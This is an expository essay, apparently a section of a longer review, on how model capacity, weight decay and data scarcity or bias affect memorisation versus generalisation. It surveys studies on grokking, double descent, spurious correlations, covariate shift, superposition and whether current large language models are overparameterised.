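Weight decay penalises large weights, whether they implement a rule or a lookup table. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model in which this distinction matters. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and d features that are pure noise. The core feature determines the label perfectly, but the model learns it slowly because ε is small.

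If there are more nuisance features than examples, the model quickly uses them to fit every label. It then has no error left from which to learn the core feature, and its accuracy on new data ends up at chance. With fewer nuisance features than examples, the model can't fit every label this way, so it gradually learns the core feature from the remaining error. This is an exact version of the scarcity argument, and it doesn't require weight decay.

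Adding weight decay wouldn't help the model with too many nuisance features. With 400 examples, 600 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, using the nuisance features to fit the labels requires squared weights that add up to about 2. The core feature's weight is the product of two trained numbers, which must multiply to 100 to make up for the faint signal. Their squares therefore add up to at least 200, so the penalty strongly favours memorising in this case.

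Too much weight decay can also stop the model from learning a rule that it would otherwise have found. With fewer nuisance features than examples, the share of the correct answer that comes from the core feature ends at

1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if this is negative. Here λ is the strength of the weight decay and q is the fraction of the variation in the training labels that the nuisance features can't fit. With 360 nuisance features and 400 examples, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves 90% of the core feature's contribution, while 0.001 removes it entirely.

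Strong penalties do seem to help language models that have to train repeatedly on a small dataset. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that the usual weight decay didn't prevent overfitting, and that the best setting for the largest models was 30 times as strong. Loss kept falling as the models grew when weight decay, learning rate and number of passes were tuned together for each size. This held for models with up to 140 times as many parameters per token as a standard recipe recommends.

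Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula that isolates the extra loss from repeating data. Strong weight decay reduced the formula's overfitting coefficient by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that strong weight decay also helped diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. These results show that weight decay can make extra capacity useful when data are scarce, but not whether the models formed coarser features or merely overfitted less.

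### Extra capacity in the wrong place

In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) show that the kind of capacity matters as well as the amount. They trained a linear model with fixed features to subtract modulo 97. Each feature was a wave across the table of number pairs, and a single wave was enough to give every answer. They then added waves without changing the weight decay or the 3,763 training pairs.

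| Waves available | Best accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 2,401 | 91% |
| 3,249 | 51% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |

With still more waves, accuracy fell to 7%. The decline began while the model had fewer waves than examples, so it can't have been caused by having room to store every label. The extra waves are unrelated to the correct one across the full table but overlap with it on the training pairs, so the penalty spreads weight onto them. Longer training doesn't help because the model is already converging to the wrong solution.

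When Kam and colleagues switched off all but 1,089 of the 4,225 waves, accuracy returned to 100%. They conclude that the active features matter rather than the model's nominal size. But a switched-off feature does nothing, so this is much the same as using a smaller model. They also tested only one strength of weight decay, and their model couldn't learn new features. A deep network might have suppressed the irrelevant waves or combined them into useful features.

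In Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, extra units helped or hurt depending on which layers were trained. A "student" network learned to imitate a "teacher" network with M hidden units from noisy examples. The student had L more hidden units than the teacher. When the researchers trained only the first layer of a network with S-shaped units, the student's final error for a small learning rate η and noise variance σ² was about

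(ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3)

With a four-unit teacher, going from four student units to eight made the error 2.7 times as large. The extra units had nothing to learn from the teacher, so they fitted noise. Weight decay didn't help in any case tested.

When both layers were trained, extra hidden units lowered the error. With a one-unit teacher, doubling the student's hidden units halved the error. Several student units learned to copy the same teacher unit, and the second layer averaged their outputs, which cancelled some of the noise. In networks with linear or rectified linear units, extra units made no difference when both layers were trained.

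The benefit in the S-shaped networks came from averaging, so it isn't evidence of coarser features. It also doesn't bear directly on storage, because the student was trained on each example only once and had no fixed training set to memorise. When Goldt and colleagues used small, fixed training sets and trained only the first layer, the best students had more units than the teacher. Extra units can therefore help when data are scarce, even in this simple setting.

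### Does spare capacity help only with a penalty?

Abstraction doesn't require an explicit penalty such as weight decay. Power and colleagues trained their division network without one. Neyshabur and colleagues also used none, and their networks kept improving with size beyond the point where they could fit their training data. But when a network has room for both a lookup table and a rule, something has to favour the rule, because both fit the data. Weight decay can do this, and perhaps gradient descent's tendency to find small weights can too. Either can also favour the table if the examples are few or the useful feature is faint.

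The ratio of data to capacity determines whether a network can memorise its training data as a lookup table. If it can, the speeds of memorising and of learning the rule determine which solution appears first, and the regularisation and the amount of data determine which one lasts. A large network often learns both faster, so extra capacity can make the rule appear sooner without being the reason the network settles on it.

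Modular arithmetic separates memorising from generalising unusually clearly, because it has one exact rule and almost no partial solutions between that rule and a table of memorised answers. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic in a language model, which vary widely in how quickly they are learned and how efficient they are. A network could then have too few examples for one feature and plenty for another, so it would switch from storing examples to using shared features at a different point for each.

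## What happens when the training set does not represent the test data

In the modular arithmetic experiments, researchers drew the training pairs at random from the same table as the test pairs, so a rule that fitted thousands of training pairs was likely to work on the rest. But training data often leave out kinds of input that a network will have to process later. A rule that merges inputs into a few broad groups can then fit every training example and still give wrong answers on the kinds left out.

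In the four-bit world's biased training set, the first two bits always agree, so a network can score 100% in training by using either one. But a network that uses the second bit scores 50% over all sixteen inputs.

Extra capacity doesn't settle which of the first two bits the model follows when they differ. Suppose a linear model has one weight per bit, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The minimum-norm solution that fits the training set puts a weight of 1/2 on each of the first two bits and zero on the others. Whenever the first two bits differ, its output is exactly 0, halfway between the two answers. Adding a constant and every product of two or more bits gives the model sixteen features, enough to represent every function of four bits, but its minimum-norm solution stays the same.

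Extra capacity can even make the training data less informative. Suppose we add one training example in which the first two bits differ. The model with four weights now has only one exact fit, which reads the first bit and is right on all sixteen inputs. The model with sixteen weights fits the new example as an exception and still outputs 0 for the other seven inputs whose first two bits differ.

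A restriction on the learner can sometimes settle the choice instead. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* for a task in which states follow one another in a cycle. For example, 0 leads to 1, 1 leads to 2, and 2 leads back to 0, but the training set contains only the first two steps. A learner that can represent every function can fit both steps and still send 2 to any state. If the learner can only use functions made by applying some function four times in a row, the true cycle is the only one that fits. This works because the true cycle satisfies the restriction, but a learner can't check that from the training data.

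### Small samples, biased samples and changed worlds

A training set can be unrepresentative because it is too small, because it is biased, or because the world changed after training.

A small sample comes from the right source but contains too few examples. In the four-bit world, each randomly drawn input has a 50% chance of ruling out each of the irrelevant bits (the second, third and fourth). After ten draws, the chance that any of the three still fits is below 0.3%.

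A biased sample systematically leaves out some cases or contains too few of them. For example, if the first two input bits always agree in training, the learner needs examples where they differ to distinguish their effects, however many examples it already has.

The relation between the features and the target may change after training. For instance, the target might be the first bit in the training data but the second bit in the test data. Even a perfect sample of the training distribution couldn't have revealed this change.

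### Small samples and the error peak

Double descent in linear regression is partly a small-sample effect. Schaeffer and colleagues derive a formula for how far a fitted model's prediction is from that of the best possible linear model:

prediction error = Σ_r (1/σ_r) × (x · v_r) × (u_r · E)

The sum runs over the independent directions v_r in which the training inputs vary. Each term is a product of three factors:

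- **1/σ_r** is large when the training inputs vary only slightly in that direction. The number σ_r is called a singular value, and it measures the size of the variation.
- **x · v_r** is how far the test input x extends in that direction.
- **u_r · E** is how strongly the residual errors line up with the training inputs' variation in that direction. E lists the errors that even the best linear model would make on the training examples, and u_r records how much each example contributes to the variation.

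For example, suppose the best weights are (1, 1) and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Both training targets are 0.2 too high, so they are 1.2 and 0.3. The only exact fit has weights (1.2, 3). Its error is 0.2 on the test input (1, 0) but 2 on (0, 1), which matches the formula's (1/0.1) × 1 × 0.2. The training inputs barely vary in the second direction, so fitting a residual of only 0.2 moves the second weight from 1 to 3. The error in that weight is multiplied by 0.1 on the training input but by 1 on the test input.

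The smallest singular value tends to be lowest at the interpolation threshold. With few examples, each new one usually points in a direction quite different from the earlier ones. As the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, a new example is unlikely to have a large component in the one direction the others missed. Beyond the threshold, further examples add variation in the directions where the earlier ones had little.

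Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on data about life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. Ordinary linear regression had a sharp error peak on all three. They then removed one factor at a time, by discarding small singular values, keeping the test inputs within the directions the training inputs covered well, or replacing the targets with values a linear model could predict exactly. Each change alone removed the peak. The residuals don't have to be random noise, since a linear model also leaves residuals when the true relation is curved.

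With more parameters than examples, the error has another term:

x · (Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X − I)β*

Here X contains the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and β* is the best set of weights. This term is the error from directions in which the training inputs don't vary at all. In the example above, dropping the second training input leaves the second weight at zero, so the error on (0, 1) becomes −1. That is half the size of the error with both training inputs, but it would remain even if the data had no noise.

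The biased four-bit sample produces only this second kind of error. Its inputs never vary in the direction that separates the first bit from the second, and its targets contain no noise. The peak comes from directions that the training set covers poorly, so getting past it doesn't reduce the error from a direction that the set misses entirely.

### When the sample stops mattering

If a small sample is the only problem, two networks trained on separate samples should become more alike as the samples grow. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, using diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then started both networks in each pair from the same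 noise.

| Photographs in each training set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training photographs |
| 1,000 | Distorted versions of training photographs |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face |

With 100,000 photographs, the networks also removed noise equally well from training images and new ones. The two networks had learned almost the same function from entirely different examples, which is stronger evidence of generalisation than a low test error.

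The networks also discarded detail systematically. A network in effect splits each noisy image into patterns and multiplies each pattern by a factor, which is near 1 for patterns it keeps and near 0 for those it removes. The patterns were mostly ripples that followed the image's edges or filled its smooth areas. This resembles coarse-graining, since changes to the removed patterns barely affect the output. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues varied the number of photographs, not the size of the network, so they didn't show that spare capacity helped.

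Agreement between networks doesn't prove that they are right, because it shows low variance but not low bias. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on artificial images for which ripple patterns were not the best choice, the networks still used some of them. In the main experiment, both training sets came from one collection of celebrity photographs, so any bias in that collection would affect both networks and they would agree on it.

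### Minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied what larger models do with a biased sample. They used two image collections in which an irrelevant feature usually matches the label:

- In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blonde hair. Most blonde people in the collection are women, so gender is a shortcut.
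- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is a shortcut.

Each collection has four groups, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues recorded the average error and the error on the worst group. They trained the models with reweighting, which gives each group the same total influence on the training loss, however few examples it has.

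The CelebA experiment varied the width of a convolutional network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. The Waterbirds classifiers used up to 10,000 random features computed from a fixed network's output. Their lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and none that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%.

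In ordinary training without reweighting, increasing model size did not cause the same harm. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Reweighting helped only the small models. A large model can minimise the reweighted objective by memorising the minority examples, and once a model fits every example, weighting some more heavily makes little difference to the solution.

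Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 examples, of which 90% were in the majority. The spurious feature was almost free of noise, while the core feature, which determines the label in every group, was very noisy. A model has to memorise the examples that are mislabelled by the feature it relies on. By a rough count, the core feature mislabels about 16% of the examples, or 476, while the spurious feature mislabels only the 300 minority examples, which might explain why a model would rely on the spurious feature.

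| Training set | To memorise if the model uses the shortcut | To memorise if it uses the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 majority, 300 minority | 300 | 476 |
| 1,500 of each | 1,500 | 476 |
| 300 of each | 300 | 95 |

The experiments matched this count. With a 90% majority, an underparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models' error levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were the same size, overparameterised models had lower worst-group error than all the smaller ones. Increasing model size also stopped raising this error when the spurious feature was noisy enough compared with the core feature. So larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was more informative than the core feature.

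Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models. With enough extra noise features, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds, whereas a model with no such features can keep it below a quarter. The proof requires a majority of at least 99.95%, far larger than in their experiments.

One possible remedy is to balance the groups. Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples at random until all four groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then had lower error both on average and for the worst group. The last row of the table shows the results for CelebA.

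| Training | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all data | Widest | 4.6% | Above 50% |
| Reweighted, all data | Narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary, equal groups | Overparameterised | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large network therefore did better on the worst group when trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data than when trained on all of it. It had enough capacity to learn hair colour in both cases, but only the balanced data made this easier than using gender and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues inferred this explanation from the errors and didn't examine the hidden layers.

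Shortcuts, features that predict the labels in most of the training set but may not in the test data, are a problem for the argument that spare capacity leads to predictive features. A large network can keep using a shortcut and memorise the training examples it gets wrong. A small network that can't memorise those exceptions may have to find a feature that predicts better.

### Shifts that larger models handle better

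Larger models are more robust to some differences between training and test data. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking them to the target stays the same.

Linear regression with fewer parameters than examples shows what makes such a shift hard. With d features, m examples and noise variance σ², the test error (leaving out noise in the test target) is

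σ² × d/(m − d − 1) × the average of r_i/λ_i

where λ_i is the variance of the training inputs in direction i and r_i is the variance of the test inputs in the same direction. Suppose λ is 1.6 in half the directions and 0.4 in the other half. Without a shift, every ratio is 1. If the two halves swap in the test data, the ratios become 0.25 and 4, and the error rises by a factor of about 2.1, although the total variation is the same. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, errors are large when test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs barely explored.

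Tripuraneni and colleagues then analysed models with a random, fixed hidden layer. They proved two results for models that have more hidden units than training examples and no weight penalty, provided that the inputs have the same overall scale. Adding hidden units never increases the total error on shifted data, nor the gap between the errors on a harder and an easier shift.

They also proved that, as the model grows, its error on shifted data is a linear function of its error on unshifted data. For hard shifts, the slope is at least 1, so an improvement on unshifted data brings an equal or larger improvement on shifted data. They cited a similar pattern in image classifiers, where each extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with about 1.7 points on a newly collected test set.

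These results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues. Tripuraneni and colleagues average over all possible linear rules, so their setup has no built-in shortcut feature. They also assume that the training inputs vary at least a little in every direction, which rules out the biased four-bit sample. The hidden layer stays fixed during training, so the benefit of size can't come from learning coarser features.

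*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) distinguishes shifts that extra parameters help with from shifts they don't. It uses the linear setting of benign overfitting, where a few strong directions carry the signal and many weak ones absorb noise. In the earlier benign example, the weak directions outnumbered the training examples by 100 to 1, so the stored noise would do serious harm only if the inputs' variance in those directions were about a hundred times larger at test time than in training. Doubling the number of weak directions would double this margin. But extra parameters don't make the model more robust to shifts in the strong directions.

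### When networks abandon shortcuts

Two studies from 2026 examined when a network that has learned a shortcut goes on to learn the real rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to whether the largest number was odd or even, and the researchers varied how often this gave the right answer in training. They tested the networks only on lists for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

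The table gives the share of 30 runs, each with different starting weights, that reached 100% on this test.

| Training examples where the shortcut works | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut therefore hurt the smaller network and helped the larger one. Chou and Hoang think that the larger network learns the shortcut first, that the examples that fit it then have almost no error left and stop influencing training, and that the exceptions dominate from then on. At 90%, the exceptions had roughly 9 to 17 times as much influence on the weights as the other examples. Chou and Hoang describe this evidence as correlational.

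This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' advice to balance the groups, because the core feature in their artificial data was noisy, so a model that used it still had to memorise hundreds of examples. The odd-or-even rule is exact, so a network that finds it memorises no exceptions, while one that keeps the shortcut at 90% has to memorise about 1,600. Balancing the data removes the shortcut but doesn't make the rule easier to find. The two-layer network failed in every run at 50%, where the shortcut was no better than guessing, so relying on the shortcut can't have caused the failure.

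The comparison isn't a clean test of spare capacity either. A standard transformer layer of the size Chou and Hoang used has about 33,000 weights. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, it could store about 26,000 bits, more than the 16,384 bits in the training labels, so both networks probably had room to memorise the data. The second layer also allowed a different kind of computation. Some of the successes may not have lasted, since Chou and Hoang counted any run that reached 100% at one of their regular checks. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached 100% at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut.

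In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) added coloured borders to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Each class had its own colour, and they varied how often the border of a training photograph matched its class. They then tested the network on photographs without borders.

| Training photographs with the right border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
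| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

When colour matched the class in every training photograph, accuracy fell to chance, much as it did with the biased four-bit sample. When colour matched in 95% of them, about 2,500 of the 50,000 photographs had the wrong colour, which was enough for the network to learn a good deal about the objects themselves.

Truong and Truong argue that weight decay eventually stops a network from relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut needs larger weights than the real features do. Their evidence is weak. To explain why networks learn the shortcut first, they assume the opposite, that the shortcut needs smaller weights. In the experiment with coloured borders, the networks with the weakest weight decay did at least as well as those with moderate decay. On Waterbirds, no strength of weight decay raised the worst group's accuracy above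 10%. On a CelebA task about smiling, stronger decay slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy.

The effect of model size was unclear in these experiments. With 95% of the borders correct, ResNet18 reached 69.8% accuracy on images without borders, compared with 61.6% for a convolutional network with about a fortieth as many parameters. But each network was run only once, and their architectures differed in more than size. Changing only how ResNet18 rescales its internal activity moved its accuracy between 50.5% and 78.1%, a much larger difference than the one between the two networks.

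### Does abstraction require broad data?

If narrow data leave shortcuts in place, broader data might remove them. In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) claim more generally that depth alone isn't enough for abstraction, and that a network also needs breadth, meaning training data from a wide range of subjects.

Their argument extends the analogy with renormalisation. A physicist who coarse-grains a magnet also rescales it to its original size, and Orientale Caputo and colleagues take broader data to be the equivalent of rescaling. They describe a hidden layer by n yes/no features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. Widening the data then has three steps:

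1. Add a new, broader feature that is unrelated to the existing ones.
2. Make the state with no active features more common, so that the average number of bits needed to describe an input stays the same.
3. Drop the most detailed feature.

For example, a biologist who knows the animals of one continent might discover a second continent. To describe the animals of both with the same number of features, the biologist would need some new broad distinctions and would have to give up some fine ones, such as those between closely related species.

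Orientale Caputo and colleagues prove that repeating these steps always leads to the same distribution of states, whatever the data were about. This distribution is closely related to one in which the probability of a state is proportional to

e^(−gm)

where m is the position of the most detailed active feature and g is a constant. They call a representation more abstract the closer it comes to this limit.

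The researchers tested this on networks that learn to reproduce their data. The narrowest training sets contained only the handwritten digit 2, and the broader ones added other digits, letters, pictures of clothing and, in some cases, the CIFAR-10 photographs. In autoencoders, which squeeze each image through a narrow middle layer (here 12 units) and then reconstruct it, the middle layer came closer to the predicted distribution as the data became broader and the network deeper. In deep belief networks, which are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, layers at a given depth first approached the distribution as the data became broader, then moved away from it. In one series, adding the CIFAR-10 photographs made the representation collapse. They attribute this to the networks' limited capacity.

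The theory supports the scarcity argument more than the spare-capacity argument. Detail disappears because the numbers of features and bits are fixed, so new distinctions have to replace old ones. A larger network could keep both the old and the new distinctions. But the collapse suggests that a network also needs enough capacity for the breadth of its data.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues measure how the states are distributed but not whether they predict anything, so their results don't show that broader data lead to predictive features. The data also have to vary in the relevant features. In the biased four-bit sample, the third and fourth bits take every combination of values, but this doesn't help separate the first bit from the second.

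### When the world changes

When the relation between features and target changes, a network usually has to learn again. Whether coarse-graining helps then depends on what changed.

Suppose a network in the four-bit world has learned to keep only the first bit, and the target then becomes the opposite of that bit. The network has two internal states, so one new example of each is enough to correct its answers to all sixteen inputs, whereas a lookup table would need a new label for each input.

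But if the target becomes the second bit, the coarse network's two states carry no information about it, so the network can't do better than guessing by relabelling them and has to change its earlier layers. The lookup table still distinguishes all sixteen inputs, so it needs sixteen new labels but no new features. Spare capacity could be useful here because it lets a network keep details that don't matter yet, which is a separate benefit from coarse-graining.

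## Whether large language models have spare capacity

Keeping details that don't matter yet takes spare capacity, and large language models may have less of it than their size suggests. Much of the evidence on overparameterisation comes from image networks that pass over a small training set many times, whereas language models usually read trillions of tokens about once. Researchers still often call neural networks in general overparameterised, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues do in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

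### Tokens per parameter

A language model learns to predict each token of its training text from the tokens before it, so every token is a training example. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives parameter and token counts for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. The table counts all the parameters because all of them can store information.

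| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Share of its text it could store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4,700 | 0.03% |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9.0 | 22 | 2,400 | 0.05% |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 | 22 | 630 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 32 | 110 | 1% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 | 15.1 | 40 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 33 | 21 | 6% |

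None of these models is overparameterised by parameter count. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. Even Kimi K3 would be overparameterised only if it had trained on fewer than 2.8 trillion tokens, and every model in the table trained on more than that.

Developers deliberately choose the ratio of training tokens to parameters. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget, while around 2,000 gives a small model that needs little compute to run.

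The last column assumes the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. It counts each token of text as about 2.7 bits (1.9 nats), which is where an extrapolation in *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggests the loss would level off with unlimited data and computing power. Roughly that much of each token can't be predicted from any knowledge of language, so a model would have to store at least that much per token to reproduce its training text exactly.

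Both figures are rough, but the gap is large. Even if the biggest K2-Horizon model could use all 16 bits that store each parameter, it could hold only about 15% of its training text. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens are synthetic, and synthetic text probably takes less storage than human writing because it is easier to predict. But even if those tokens took no storage, the model could hold only a tenth of the rest at 3.6 bits per parameter.

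The remaining measure is whether a model can fit its training data exactly. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed total number of tokens while reducing the amount of distinct text and repeating it more often. After 512 passes over the same 3 million tokens, a model with 80 million parameters reached a training loss below 0.01 nats, which means it gave the right token a probability of about 99%. A model with 200 million parameters reached the same level after 160 passes over 25 million tokens. These models had about 26 and 8 parameters per distinct token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 0.05, and its training repeats most of the text far fewer times.

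So all three measures suggest that current language models are not overparameterised for their main training text. They may still be overparameterised for parts of it, such as passages that appear many times, or for later stages of training. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model went through a round of fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the number of parameters it has, although those parameters already stored what it had learned from the main text.

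People also call a model overparameterised when they can shrink it after training without making it much worse, as LeCun, Denker and Solla did with their digit network. Being able to shrink it means the function it learned needs fewer parameters, but it doesn't mean the model had room to store its training data.

### Why larger models still do better

Larger language models usually predict text better, and they don't need spare capacity to do so. A widely used formula, which Lovelace and colleagues take as their starting point, gives the loss of a model with N parameters after one pass over D tokens:

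L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in language, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. With one pass over plenty of text, adding parameters shrinks the second term. This corresponds to the left side of the classical U-shaped curve, not to the second descent.

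*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains where this improvement could come from. A layer with m units has only m directions at right angles to each other, but a language model has to represent far more than m words and concepts. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where activating one feature also slightly activates others.

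If ν features share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

When ν is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m. With 50,000 features, it is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00023 in 4,000. A network four times as wide can therefore hold the same features with about a quarter of the interference.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that had to compress inputs with up to 10,240 features into far fewer hidden units and reconstruct them. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss depended on how common the ignored features were. If the i-th feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2 and the list is very long, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. The researchers then reversed the weight decay, so that it pushed each feature's weights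 towards a fixed length instead of zero. The network now represented nearly all the features at once, and doubling its width roughly halved the loss across a wide range of feature frequencies.

They found a similar pattern in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The part of the loss that depended on size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 expected from the small network.

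The overlaps are weak evidence on their own, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The match in the loss is better evidence, but larger models in these families also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues did not work out how much of the improvement comes from depth. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

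If this account is right, larger language models make finer distinctions. A wider model separates features whose directions overlap and partly interfere in a narrower one. This helps whether the features are coarse, as whether a text is in French may be, or fine, such as a particular surname. A larger model's lower loss therefore doesn't show that it merges more inputs. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that the smaller model, which was trained on almost as many tokens as the larger one, did worse on tests of knowledge because of its size. On reasoning tasks, it did about as well as the larger model when it could generate more text before answering.

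Larger models could still coarse-grain more in some respects, as the results on OLMo2 suggest. The K2-Horizon models would allow a better comparison, because three dense models, with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. But none is overparameterised, so comparing them would show the effect of size, not of spare capacity.

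### When text is scarce

Researchers have to restrict a language model's training data to see what its spare capacity does. They also have a practical reason to do so. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for training quadruples.

The largest of its models had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 200 million tokens. That is seven parameters per token, so the model was overparameterised by count and by storage. It did worse than a model with 600 million parameters when both used the usual weight decay, but not when they used the much stronger decay described earlier.

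The researchers then trained several models from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. The table gives the lowest loss they found or predicted for each method.

| Method | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
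| The same, with settings chosen for averaging | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

A loss of 3.75 is equivalent to choosing among about 43 equally likely tokens, and 3.17 to choosing among 24. Every row below the first is an extrapolation, but the gains don't depend on the extrapolations. An average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. Three models with 300 million parameters each, together, also beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

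Averaging could help simply by reducing variance. The paper also cites a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which several features can each predict the target, a single network tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Either explanation could account for why averaging worked best when each model overfit more, with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay.

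A small model could also keep most of the gain. The researchers averaged the predictions of eight models with 300 million parameters each, had them generate text, and trained a new model of the same size as each of the eight on that text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the average and 3.57 for the best single model trained normally. The extra capacity therefore helped during training, but a model with an eighth of the parameters kept most of the improvement.

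Lovelace and colleagues describe the cost of repeating text by adding a term to the formula for a single pass. In its simplest form, the extra loss is

P × R × N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of distinct tokens, and P is a constant that depends on the training method. Twice as many parameters means twice the penalty per repetition, but a larger model may also need fewer repetitions. With 500 million distinct tokens and the same amount of computing, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 passes did better than one with 700 million trained for 10. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, was 17.7 instead of 20.4.

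Strong weight decay reduces the penalty, but Lovelace and colleagues found that it raised the loss when models trained on their text only once. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that weight decay suppresses superposition. A model needs to hold as many features as it can when text is plentiful, but many of those it could hold would be training-specific when text is scarce.

### Extra experts and repeated text

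Jha and colleagues compared ordinary models with mixtures of experts that had the same number of active parameters (those used for each token) but more in total. With 80 million active parameters, repeating the training text up to eight times did little harm to ordinary models, but four repetitions made mixtures of experts noticeably worse. At 32 repetitions, mixtures of experts, which usually do better than ordinary models, did worse. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, not the number of active ones.

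At extremely high repetition rates, the loss on new text fell again. The total number of tokens was fixed, so more repetition meant less distinct text, and past a certain point, models trained on a smaller amount of distinct text made better predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a similar effect in their translation experiment.

Jha and colleagues also switched off one expert at a time and measured how much the loss on new text rose. When the models trained on the same text 32 times instead of once, this increase was 1.1 times as large in models with 16 experts and 2.3 times as large in models with 128. The extra experts had become more specialised. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced both the specialisation and the overfitting. With enough dropout-like regularisation, mixtures of experts did better than ordinary models even after 64 repetitions.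 This is some evidence that extra capacity helps with scarce text only if something keeps it from specialising, although specialised experts aren't necessarily less coarse.

Weight decay had no clear effect in these experiments, but the strongest setting tested was 0.4. Lovelace and colleagues used 1.0, and the largest models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* did best at 3.2.

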